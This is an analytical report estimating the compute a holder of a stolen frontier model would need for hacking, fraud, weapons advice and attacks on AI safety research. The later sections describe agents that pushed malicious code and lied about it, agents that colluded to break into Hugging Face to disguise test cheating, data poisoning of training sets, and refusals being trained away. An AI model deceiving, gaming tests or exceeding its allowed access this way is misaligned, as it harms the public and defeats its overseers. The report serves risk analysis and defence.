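On the server, writing 2 million tokens takes between five and six hours, and reading adds little. On the workstation, writing takes 4.6 days and reading adds about eight hours, for a total of about five days. Reading takes that long because there are 3 million newly read tokens, and each needs about 100 billion operations, two for every active parameter.

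| Level | One run by itself | Most runs in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation | about 5 days | 6 |
| One server | 5 to 6 hours | about 2,000 |
| Small cluster | 5 to 6 hours | about 23,000 |

The monthly totals for the server and the cluster assume that each server works on more than a hundred runs at once, which lengthens each run to nearly two days. They are based on the 130 million written tokens per day measured for V4 Pro, which gives 65 runs a day. The test of K3 on newer chips measured 5.4 billion tokens a day, including input, which gives 54. The two estimates are close, given how differently the testers measured.

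A less optimized set-up would do far worse, even with twice the hardware. The user who ran K3 on sixteen H200s had enough memory for only two agents, each with a 130,000-token history. At the speed that user measured, the two agents together would complete fewer than two runs a day.

The workstation's figure also depends on the assumptions. If the model wrote one token in ten, its run would take more than three weeks. If the machine had to recompute the whole history at every step, reading alone would take over eleven days. A model of K3's size, running from ordinary memory at perhaps two tokens per second, would need nearly twelve days just to write its 2 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra may be even larger, in which case it might not fit into a workstation.

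### Why a price list gives the wrong cost

AISI's dollar figures are what a customer would pay a company to run the model. They include the company's profit and depend on its discounts and how busy its machines are. Opus 4.5 costs about seventy times as much per run as V4 Pro. Some of that gap may be because Opus 4.5 is a larger model, but outsiders can't tell how much. AISI also warns that it used the developers' advertised prices for the open-weight models but ran them on other companies' servers, so the real cost of the computing may differ.

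The holder of a stolen model pays for hardware instead. At the rental price of $3 per GPU per hour mentioned earlier, a server costs $24 an hour. One run would cost about $130 on an otherwise idle server, or about $11 on a server kept busy with 54 runs a day. On a workstation that draws a kilowatt, five days of electricity might cost about $20.

V4 Pro's $1.19 is well below even the $11. Perhaps professional providers run the model much more efficiently, or the model writes fewer than one in fifty of the tokens, or DeepSeek sells below cost. Whatever the reason, money is unlikely to stop anyone who already has a stolen frontier model and a machine that can run it, but they can run out of time on the machine.

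### How far the tests carry over to real networks

AISI disabled the models' safeguards for Zero Energy and cautions that the results don't reflect public use. This caveat matters a lot for the hosted model, where the safeguards stay on. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The caveat mostly doesn't apply to a stolen copy, because whoever holds it can train it to stop refusing.

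Other caveats do apply to a thief. Zorz reports that a configuration mistake in Zero Energy's router let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the latest updates. The range therefore lacked some of the difficulty AISI had designed into it, and nobody knows whether the models would have got in without the router mistake.

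The network was also unusually simple, with no cloud services, real users or old systems. Most companies use cloud services, so the models' success may not carry over to them. But forgotten old systems tend to make real networks easier to enter. AISI adds that better agent software, larger budgets or a human guiding the agent could improve on its results.

The most important omission is probably the defenders. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, which the models overcame, but no person or AI to respond to alarms. A model that sets off alarms for 15 hours can succeed there but still fail on a network where somebody reads them. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested frontier models on an open set of ranges and found that they left warning signals under defensive pressure and that their results varied a lot from run to run. *Sovereign by necessity* cites the NCSC's view that AI attacks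 tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. The NCSC wrote that in March 2026, before large jumps in AI ability, so it may be out of date.

A more capable model isn't necessarily better at evading detection. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on the tasks that test this and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, although Astra did much better at almost everything else.

Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges against real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in widely used products. Astra's success rate was 63% on the challenges that Irregular had predicted to be easy, 30% on the medium ones and 39% on the hard ones. The higher rate on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that Irregular's predictions of difficulty were rough. Neither model solved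 any challenge in the top class, Elite, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

That seems to conflict with Zero Energy, which AISI thinks supports OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for hacking. Under OpenAI's criteria, a model qualifies if it can either develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is evidence for the second, and Irregular's results show that GPT-6 Astra was still far from mastering the first. A well-designed company network can still run flawed products, so it can be hard for most attackers to breach without being hardened in Irregular's sense.

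### Break-ins in the autumn of 2026

Criminals have used cheap models to attack real companies. In early October, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge started finding control panels that hackers had left open to the internet. The panels were for Cairn, a free program that coordinates AI agents. *Inside Cairn* (2026), Fagerland's report, counts more than 20 panels that were probably in malicious use. He could watch attacks through them as they happened.

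The busiest attacker was a Chinese speaker who targeted online shops in four countries from 25 September. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reports that by mid-October the hacker's AI agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into those of over 100 companies, apparently using both DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's Claude Code. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, and a successful break-in typically took around 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the tokens cost roughly $5,000.

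That is about $4 per attempt, or $50 per success at a success rate of around 8%. Reuters, whose story Claims Journal carried, couldn't establish how much data the hacker took. Deere, the farm equipment maker, had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said its breached site was standalone and held only product support information. Getting into a company's website falls far short of controlling its internal network, so this campaign doesn't confirm the results on AISI's ranges.

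Another attacker Fagerland watched did steal a trove of credit card data. In September the Israeli firm Gambit Security described a separate hacking campaign, also driven by AI agents, in which attackers breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 card records.

Someone with a stolen model and a single well-run server might have been able to run the campaign against the online shops in the three weeks or so it took, depending on how many tokens it used. At the prices AISI paid on The Last Ones, $4 buys about 5 million tokens from Opus 4.5 or about 350 million from V4 Pro, so the whole campaign would have used between 6 billion and 420 billion tokens. The server would need between one day and nine weeks to process that many. A workstation would need close to ten months even for 6 billion.

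### What limits the attacker at each level

On a workstation, an attacker who needs many break-ins is limited mainly by computing power. Six long attempts a month can't sustain a criminal business if only 8% of them succeed. Computing power is less of a limit for a patient attacker with one weakly defended target. If a model of the example's size succeeded as often as the newer Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones, the first success would take a little over eight days on average. At GPT-5.5's success rate, it would take about 17 days.

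Those averages assume that each attempt starts afresh, as it does on a cyber range. A real network doesn't reset between attempts. A failed attempt may alert the network's owner, but it may also leave progress that a later attempt can use. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) saw one model use the progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money.

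For most criminals with one server, computation is no longer the main limit. Hacking skill used to be the next limit, but it now matters much less. In an earlier RAND experiment, people with 2025 chatbots and eight hours almost never solved the harder hacking challenges. When Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, with simple prompts and almost no human help, it solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. A thief still needs the separate skill of getting a stolen model running.

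The server's owner is more likely to lack access than computation. The Last Ones starts the agent inside the network, and Zero Energy lets it connect from the start. An attacker targeting a real company first has to find a way to reach its internal machines. The autumn campaign suggests that over nine tenths of targets keep attackers out, at least when the models are cheap and the attempts are short. More computation would help with some of these targets, but an attacker who doesn't mind which company they breach can move on to the next one.

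A small cluster could make nearly 800 long attempts a day, whereas the autumn campaign made fewer than 60 of any length. Few criminals would have a use for so many. A state with one well-protected target might, but extra chips would help it little. In AISI's illustration, twelve times the computation (about 3.6 doublings) adds 19 percentage points to the success rate within a fixed time. More computation doesn't help with a task that the model can't do. At this level, the main limit is probably the defenders' response. Running more agents against the same network gives its defenders more chances to notice the attack and doesn't make any of the agents harder to detect.

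## Fraud, persuasion and weapons advice

An AI agent needs hours of trial and error to break into a company's network, but a scam email or political post takes at most a few hundred tokens. A campaign mostly involves writing many of them. In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) took four examples of fraud and propaganda and estimated what hardware an AI system would need to repeat them at the same scale.

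### Four campaigns on ten old chips

Two of the examples are single events. In 2015, criminals posing as employees of Ubiquiti, a maker of network equipment, tricked real employees into sending them more than $46 million. Around the Brexit referendum, 13,000 automated Twitter accounts posted about 65,000 divisive messages in two weeks. The other two are common types of crime: extortion with fake nude images, modelled on the DeepNude app of 2019, and phone scams that use a cloned voice.

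Puri split each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio, and gave each quantity a range.

| Campaign | What the models have to produce | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Email fraud | 2,500–25,000 emails of 100–500 tokens, and two images | 15–30 days |
| Political botnet | 50,000–100,000 posts of 50–100 tokens | 15–30 days |
| Fake nude images | 75,000–150,000 images | 50–100 days |
| Voice-cloning call | one spoken reply of 10–30 tokens | 1–2 seconds |

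Puri then ran small, free models for each kind of task on a V100, an NVIDIA GPU from 2017, and measured how much arithmetic and memory traffic each piece took. The hardware that a campaign needs follows from

required speed = total work for all text, images and audio ÷ time allowed

with one calculation for arithmetic and another for memory traffic. To allow for uncertainty, Puri drew values at random from the ranges many times and kept the middle 95% of the results. Puri also multiplied the upper estimate by ten, to cover extra work such as researching the victims, and divided the lower one by ten, to allow for more efficient software.

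A single V100 could cover much of the estimated range for each of the four campaigns, as could an Apple M2 Ultra, a chip found in desktop computers. Ten V100s exceeded the upper estimate for all four, and Puri found that they would cost "mere thousands of dollars" on eBay. Together, they have about a quarter of the memory bandwidth of a server with eight H200s.

Token counts support the same conclusion. The botnet's posts total 2.5 million to 10 million tokens. DeepSeek V4 Flash generated about 30 million tokens a day on the four workstation GPUs that Helix tested, so it could produce the whole campaign within eight hours. A stolen model with 1 trillion parameters could generate at most 864,000 tokens a day on a workstation, and at that rate it would finish in three to twelve days.

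In the phone scam, however, the holder can't make up for slow hardware by waiting. A reply of 30 tokens within two seconds requires at least 15 tokens per second, and the same workstation can generate at most 10. A scammer with that machine would do better with a small free model than with the stolen one.

### Why stricter chip limits would stop ordinary work too

Governments could try to stop these campaigns by tightening their limits on chips. To see what else that would stop, Puri estimated the computation behind five ordinary tasks:

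- predicting the structures of 559 proteins;
- training a recommendation system;
- recognising objects for a self-driving car over four hours;
- transcribing a day of calls at a small call centre;
- screening a day of email for scams at a company of 1,000 people.

Puri concludes that the research and the businesses each take more computation than any of the campaigns, so a limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would also stop the other two.

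The figures don't fully support this. A model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it writes, so the botnet takes between 10¹⁶ operations (2.5 million tokens from a model with 2 billion parameters) and 6 × 10¹⁷ (10 million tokens from one with 30 billion). Puri estimates at most 10¹⁴ for the call centre and 10¹⁵ for the email filter. The filter estimate is too low because it assumes 800,000 tokens, whereas 1,000 employees who each receive 100 emails of 100 tokens receive 10 million in total. Correcting this raises the filter to about 10¹⁶, the same as the smallest version of the botnet. Of the five tasks, only training the recommendation system, at 10¹⁸ or more, clearly takes more operations than the botnet.

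The argument against stricter limits still holds, though, because governments restrict who can have a chip, not how many operations each owner performs. A chip fast enough for the botnet is also fast enough for a biology laboratory or a small company, and Apple sells it to anyone. To keep such chips from fraudsters, a government would have to keep them from nearly everybody. Puri accepts that limits on computing power still help against harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance and swarms of drones.

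### Whether small models are good enough

All these estimates assume that models with no more than 30 billion parameters are capable enough, which Puri admits is not yet proven. The evidence is fairly good for persuasion and fakes. Puri cites an experiment in which open-weight models with as few as 7 billion parameters were as politically persuasive as many larger ones. In two others, people correctly identified fake faces and voices only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, even though the models that made the fakes were tiny by current standards.

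The evidence on targeted phishing is less direct. Puri cites an experiment in which emails written by Claude 3.5, a hosted model of unknown size, worked as well as those of human experts. Puri infers that small free models could match it because several with under 32 billion parameters rank above it on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two answers. But a model can write answers that visitors like without being good at deceiving a particular person over weeks of correspondence.

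The simulation also covers only the production of text, images and sound. In the email fraud, Puri assumes that the attackers already control the corporate accounts from which they write. The botnet needed 13,000 Twitter accounts that the platform hadn't yet closed, and every fraud needs some way to receive the money. Access to accounts and ways to receive money are more likely than computing power to limit fraud, because more chips would let a fraudster write more messages but not deliver them or collect the money.

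### How many tokens weapons advice takes

Advice on biological or chemical weapons also needs little computation, because one person can ask only so many questions. The best public measure of how much AI advice helps novices comes from a laboratory trial by the research group Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience attempted harmless tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. About half could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

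The participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks. A workstation running the 1-trillion-parameter example could generate that many in less than two days.

Newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a similar exchange today could take many more tokens. If each answer took 10,000 tokens, 23 answers a day would take 230,000, about a quarter of what the workstation can write in a day, and each answer would take around 17 minutes. A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, at just under four tokens per second, would need more than 40 minutes per answer and about 16 hours for the day's questions. That is slow, but the experiments themselves take days or weeks. Advice on chemical weapons should take a similar number of tokens because it also consists of questions and answers, although most of the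 public evidence is about biology.

Extra computation also doesn't seem to make the advice much better. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) had several copies of a model answer the same biology question and took the most common answer. This did not raise the model's score on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. In Active Site's trial, participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

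### What models add in practice

Models help beginners a great deal with computer-based biology problems. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners up to 13 hours for difficult problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. The newsletter post *Novice Uplift?* notes that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so even the beginners with models got most answers wrong. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them.

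It was unclear whether this carries over to the laboratory. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, recounts this result in a co-author's reflections on the Active Site trial. But answering such questions is different from helping a beginner do the work.

In the trial, 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models may therefore have hindered people slightly or helped them substantially. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, so with only nine completions they had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. The group with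 models did get further on average, and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more people succeeded with models than without.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the conversations and laboratory notebooks from one of the tasks, suggests that bad advice was part of the problem. The task began with a choice of materials that participants could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several materials, only some of which were right. Just 29 went on to use a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that the original count implies.

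Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. They caution that the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the lab work anyway. Still, the trial is weak evidence about how much a frontier model stolen today could help a beginner.

### Materials, equipment and hands-on skill

People who doubt the danger of weapons advice often argue that would-be attackers can already get the information but lack materials, equipment and practical skill, which a model can't supply in a conversation. The trial partly supports this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading. The organisers also provided a fully equipped laboratory and its supplies, which a real attacker would have to acquire without attracting attention.

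Researchers disagree about how much protection the lack of skill gives. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) separates routine laboratory technique from expert judgment. The three researchers work at SecureBio, a non-profit that tries to reduce biological risks, and have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They estimate that a beginner can learn the basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and a whole procedure in weeks to months. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to harm need only the routine skills. But the number of people who learn these skills as students is weak evidence of how many could use them alone and in secret.

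Laboratory robots can do some of the manual work. In a test for *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, a model wrote instructions for a robot, which then assembled DNA correctly in all three attempts. The model's first versions contained errors, but it fixed them after receiving the error messages. An attacker could use a robot for this work in place of a skilled lab worker, but would have to buy one.

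Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that models could already guide motivated users through developing a biological weapon. The trial's results make that hard to accept for the average beginner with a mid-2025 model, but it is more plausible for someone with training. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with a basic university education in biology may gain more than beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

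Forecasters also seem to think that skill is only one of several barriers. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents considered a future trial in which models made beginners five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

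If the reply is right, weapons advice may be less dangerous than it first appears, but not because computing power is scarce. More chips can't substitute for a laboratory, and someone who has a laboratory doesn't need them. Controls on materials and equipment could still work after someone steals a model.

### What a stolen model adds to the free ones

The evidence on fraud raises the objection that a stolen frontier model may add little harm beyond what free models already make possible. If a small free model is good enough for a scam, a criminal has little reason to steal a frontier model or buy a stolen one.

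For bulk fraud, the objection is largely right, and scarce computing power strengthens it. A model with 7 billion parameters at 4 bits each reads 3.5 GB of weights per token, compared with 50 GB for the 1-trillion-parameter example, so it can generate about 14 times as many tokens on the same machine. If both models produce equally convincing messages, a fraudster who is short of chips should prefer the smaller one.

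It is less clear whether small models are enough for fraud against a single valuable target. An agent that researches a finance director, keeps a false identity consistent for weeks and adapts to suspicious questions may gain a lot from a frontier model. A few such attempts would also fit within a workstation's token budget. The experiments with single messages don't test this kind of fraud.

A stolen copy might provide expert advice that public models refuse to give or don't know enough to give. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons, and it blocked that use (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The holder of a stolen copy escapes this monitoring, but so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model, so refusals and monitoring matter less than they might seem to.

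Open-weight models refuse many harmful requests. Reflection AI's Beam model refuses or deflects 88.9% of them, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). But a user can train the refusals away, as a thief would with a stolen model. Beam's 501 billion parameters take up about 250 GB at 4 bits each, which fits easily in a large workstation's memory. Even hosted models didn't always refuse effectively in 2025. In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed.

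The marginal harm therefore depends mainly on how much more the stolen model knows than the best free one. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI examined a similar question in August 2025, before the company released its open-weight model gpt-oss. They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, after which it refused almost none. They then trained it further on biology, with access to a web browser, to make it as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars, far more than most holders of a stolen model would have if chips were scarce.

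The altered model scored below o3 on most of OpenAI's own biology tests, and it was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It did about as well as other open-weight models, or slightly better. OpenAI hadn't given those models the same extra training, so any real gap was probably smaller. The company concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk. OpenAI had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but its method was more demanding than testing only the released version.

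The same study also includes a model whose theft might have mattered, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI was already treating it as "High" capability in biology, meaning it could give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and had judged o3 to be below that level. Someone who stole the model behind ChatGPT Agent would probably have had better advice than any free model could give at the time, and could have run it on a single server if it was of ordinary size.

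That advantage would matter most to people who already have a laboratory and trained staff, because materials and skill limit them least. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a separate work on who might misuse open-weight models, cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. One server would give a small state programme enough computing power to test whether the model helps.

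Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging models only by marginal harm, because a series of releases can together make what is freely available dangerous even if each adds only a little.

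## Attacks on safety research from outside

Unlike bulk fraud, some attacks can do a lot of damage with a single success because much other work depends on the target. Someone with a stolen model and few chips would do best to look for such targets, and AI safety research may be one.

### The small-target argument

Take R tokens per day, B tokens per attempt and a chance of success p, as before. If one success does an amount of harm H, then

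expected harm per day = (R ÷ B) × p × H

A shortage of chips lowers R, but the holder of a stolen model can compensate by choosing a target with a low B and a high H, meaning one that is easy to attack and that many people rely on. The standard example in computer security is a program that two volunteers maintain and thousands of companies install.

A holder of a stolen model with plenty of chips would pick the same first targets as one with few. The number of such targets is limited, so the extra chips would go to targets that matter less. Limits on computing power should therefore reduce harm from attacks on safety research less than they reduce fraud.

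Safety research fits the description fairly well. By one informal count, the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical safety research in 2025 and about 500 on policy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The field has probably grown since 2025, because the number of safety papers at large machine-learning conferences rose more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2026. Many of these researchers test models with the same free programs and public datasets. Developers use some of the results to decide whether a model is safe to release, so an error in one popular test could mislead several companies.

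A hostile state or a model that had escaped from its developer might gain from slowing safety research down, but a criminal would not. In 2023 Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's team working on the alignment of very capable models, wrote that an escaped model probably couldn't compete at building better models, so its abilities would become outdated. He thought it might instead pay for computing through crime, or "interfere with prosocial AI efforts". His example was sabotage of government regulation of rogue AI systems, so applying the remark to safety research goes beyond what he wrote. He also thought the result would not necessarily be catastrophic.

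There is little evidence that current models would attack safety research unprompted. AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage it, though when sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it at about twice the rate of the older Opus 4.6. The models may have behaved better because they suspected they were being tested. But someone who holds a stolen copy can tell it to attack safety research, whether or not it would do so unprompted.

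### What an attacker could aim at

The table sorts the possible targets. The token figures are rough estimates and count everything the model reads and writes.

| Target | What a successful attack would do | Tokens | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Expose a researcher's unpublished work, waste their time or drive them out of the field | Under 1 million for messages, about 100 million for a break-in | The researcher notices, or a colleague checks with them directly |
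| Shared software | Give access to laboratories that install it, or falsify test results | 100–200 million | Maintainers' reviews, automated scanners, results that differ from other programs' |
| Training and test data | Plant a flaw in models, or make a dangerous model look safe | Under 1 million to write the data, about 100 million for a break-in | Comparison with saved copies, scores that conflict with private tests |
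| Published findings | Send other researchers in the wrong direction | 1–10 million | Failed attempts to repeat the result |

The figure for a break-in is the budget for one long attempt on AISI's cyber ranges. A 10,000-word paper is only about 13,000 tokens long, but the estimate in the table is much higher because it allows for reasoning and many drafts.

A workstation could handle every attempt in the table. Running the 1-trillion-parameter model from the earlier example, it would need about ten days for even the attempt that takes the most computing. Lack of access or getting caught is more likely to stop the holder of the stolen model than a shortage of computing power.

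People are the easiest targets to reach, but attacks on them tend to be visible. Anthropic reports that a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Generating an essay like that takes almost no computing power. A campaign of such essays against safety researchers would quickly attract attention, although it might still wear some people down.

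### Flaws planted in training data

In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many corrupted documents it takes to plant a flaw in a language model. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents in the training data. They chose a fairly harmless flaw, which made the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt.

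The attack worked reliably on models of every size in the study with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest model learned from more than twenty times as much text as the smallest, yet the same 250 documents were enough for both. They came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Many people had assumed instead that an attacker would have to corrupt a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to attack.

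A workstation could write that much in half a day, so a shortage of chips offers almost no protection here. The difficulty of reaching the training data offers more. The researchers controlled that data, whereas an outsider would have to get documents past a developer's filters without knowing what the developer collects. The study also doesn't show that the same number of documents would be enough for a model with a trillion parameters, or for a flaw subtler than gibberish.

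Safety research is at risk partly because researchers train their own small models, often on public datasets. One corrupted dataset could distort many experiments, and the flaw might stay hidden for a long time because ordinary testing is unlikely to include the phrase that triggers it.

Planted flaws would matter most once AI systems do much of AI research, since a corrupted model could then pass the flaw on to its successors. A developer that records the origin of all its training data could at least trace the damage afterwards.

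### Malicious changes to shared software

The best-documented attack by an AI agent on shared software happened during a safety test. In July 2026, AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge, which was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Across 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

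In the most serious case, the agent apparently mistook a public software project for part of the challenge. It submitted malicious code to the project, then used false identities to press the maintainers to accept it. A suspicious member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment, and someone warned publicly that it contained malware. The agent denied this and used one of its false identities to support the denial. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

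AISI had switched off the developer's filters against hacking and deliberately given the agent open access to the internet. The blogger and programmer Willison (2026) called attacks on real targets under those conditions "entirely unsurprising". A thief could easily create the same conditions. The agent had no special access to the project, and it set up its own accounts.

The timeline that Willison reproduces from AISI's technical report covers 34.5 hours. If Mythos 5 used tokens as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra did on the Zero Energy range, the attack took about 160 million tokens, which would take the workstation about eight days. The true token count may well be lower, since Mythos 5 probably spent some of those hours waiting for people to reply. Such waits also make slow hardware less of a handicap in an attack on people than in one on machines.

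Someone running a stolen model on slow hardware could also build up an attack over several attempts. One of AISI's agents left accounts and instructions on GitHub, which hosted the project, and later agents working on the same challenge found and used them.

AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because data was leaving through an anonymity network. Nobody was monitoring the test as it ran. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the NCSC, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in this and similar incidents. A thief has no reason to monitor a stolen model for other people's benefit, so detection would depend entirely on the targets. The targets detected this attack, but AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

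Anthropic reports four incidents, separate from AISI's, in which Claude was mistakenly connected to the internet during tests that it had been told were simulations. In one of them, the attack got further than in AISI's. Claude published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before automated scanners caught it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details from there to reach further systems. Neither this agent nor AISI's was trying to harm safety research, but a laboratory that installs public software faces the same risk.

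Defenders can't rely on the model's own training to prevent such attacks, even if no thief tampers with it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the AISI incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They found similar results in other developers' models, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

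### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Safety researchers get many of their models and datasets from Hugging Face, so the July 2026 break-in there is relevant even though the attackers weren't trying to harm research. The attackers were OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, which helps the company decide which safeguards a model needs.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to produce the answers to the safety test. They broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could pass off their cheating as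 legitimate.

They mistakenly thought they needed to get around the check. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its version of the scoring didn't include that check, so the effort did nothing for their scores.

The agents nevertheless gained extensive access to Hugging Face's systems. One found 14 users' login credentials exposed on the internet, all of which allowed changes to material on the platform. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents then ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Within 13 hours of taking over the first server, they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

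They also copied private test data, some of it into public datasets. This can damage research because, once a test's answers are public, nobody can tell whether a model solved the questions or had already seen the answers. Altering data that researchers download would do more harm. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reports that Hugging Face had found no evidence of changes to its public models or software.

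Agents came closer to altering a test at OpenAI. They replaced a trusted component of CyberGym, another hacking test, with their own version in a software repository that the company's test machines used. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. If one had, the agents could have falsified a result without solving the task.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had far more computing power than a thief with few chips would have. Some had reasoning-token budgets "far beyond those available for OpenAI's external products", according to OpenAI's report, quoted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI also found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning drove the incident.

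It is harder to estimate what a thief would need to repeat it. At DeepSeek V4 Pro's figure of 117 streams per H200 server, 700 agents would fit on six servers and all 1,200 on eleven, both within the small cluster. But agents that work for days build up long histories, and the memory for those could require several times as many servers. Tens of thousands of agents would take well over a hundred servers even without long histories.

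A thief could manage with fewer agents, because most of OpenAI's agents never found the others, and a thief could instruct a small team to cooperate from the start. The attack was also wasteful, since most of the 17,600 actions Hugging Face recorded failed (Fortune, 2026). If each action took about 67,000 tokens, like a step in the earlier estimate for a cyber range, the recorded actions would take 1.2 billion tokens. A workstation would need about two months to process that many, and a busy server could do it within a day. These figures leave out most of the effort that went into finding a way in, so the whole attack probably took much more computing power.

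Hugging Face cut off the attackers' access on 13 July, three days after an agent found the exposed credentials. OpenAI took longer, although the attack was running on its own machines. An alert on 19 July prompted the investigation that, on 20 July, connected OpenAI's agents to the break-in. In late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders of the security response didn't understand what this meant.

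### Obstacles to a successful attack

Researchers try to repeat important results, and a false finding that nobody can reproduce loses its influence. Replication works well against a fabricated paper but less well against corrupted software or data, because a second team that uses the same program or dataset will get the same wrong answer. An independent check requires different tools, and even then it may take months.

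Developers also keep private tests, which an outsider can't change without breaking in. If a model looked safe on a public test and dangerous on a private one, the developer would have good reason to investigate. In the Hugging Face case, agents copied private data from someone else's platform, so developers need to be careful about where they store such tests. A copied test is still less dangerous than a falsified one, because the developer loses a way of measuring its models but can replace the test once it knows about the theft.

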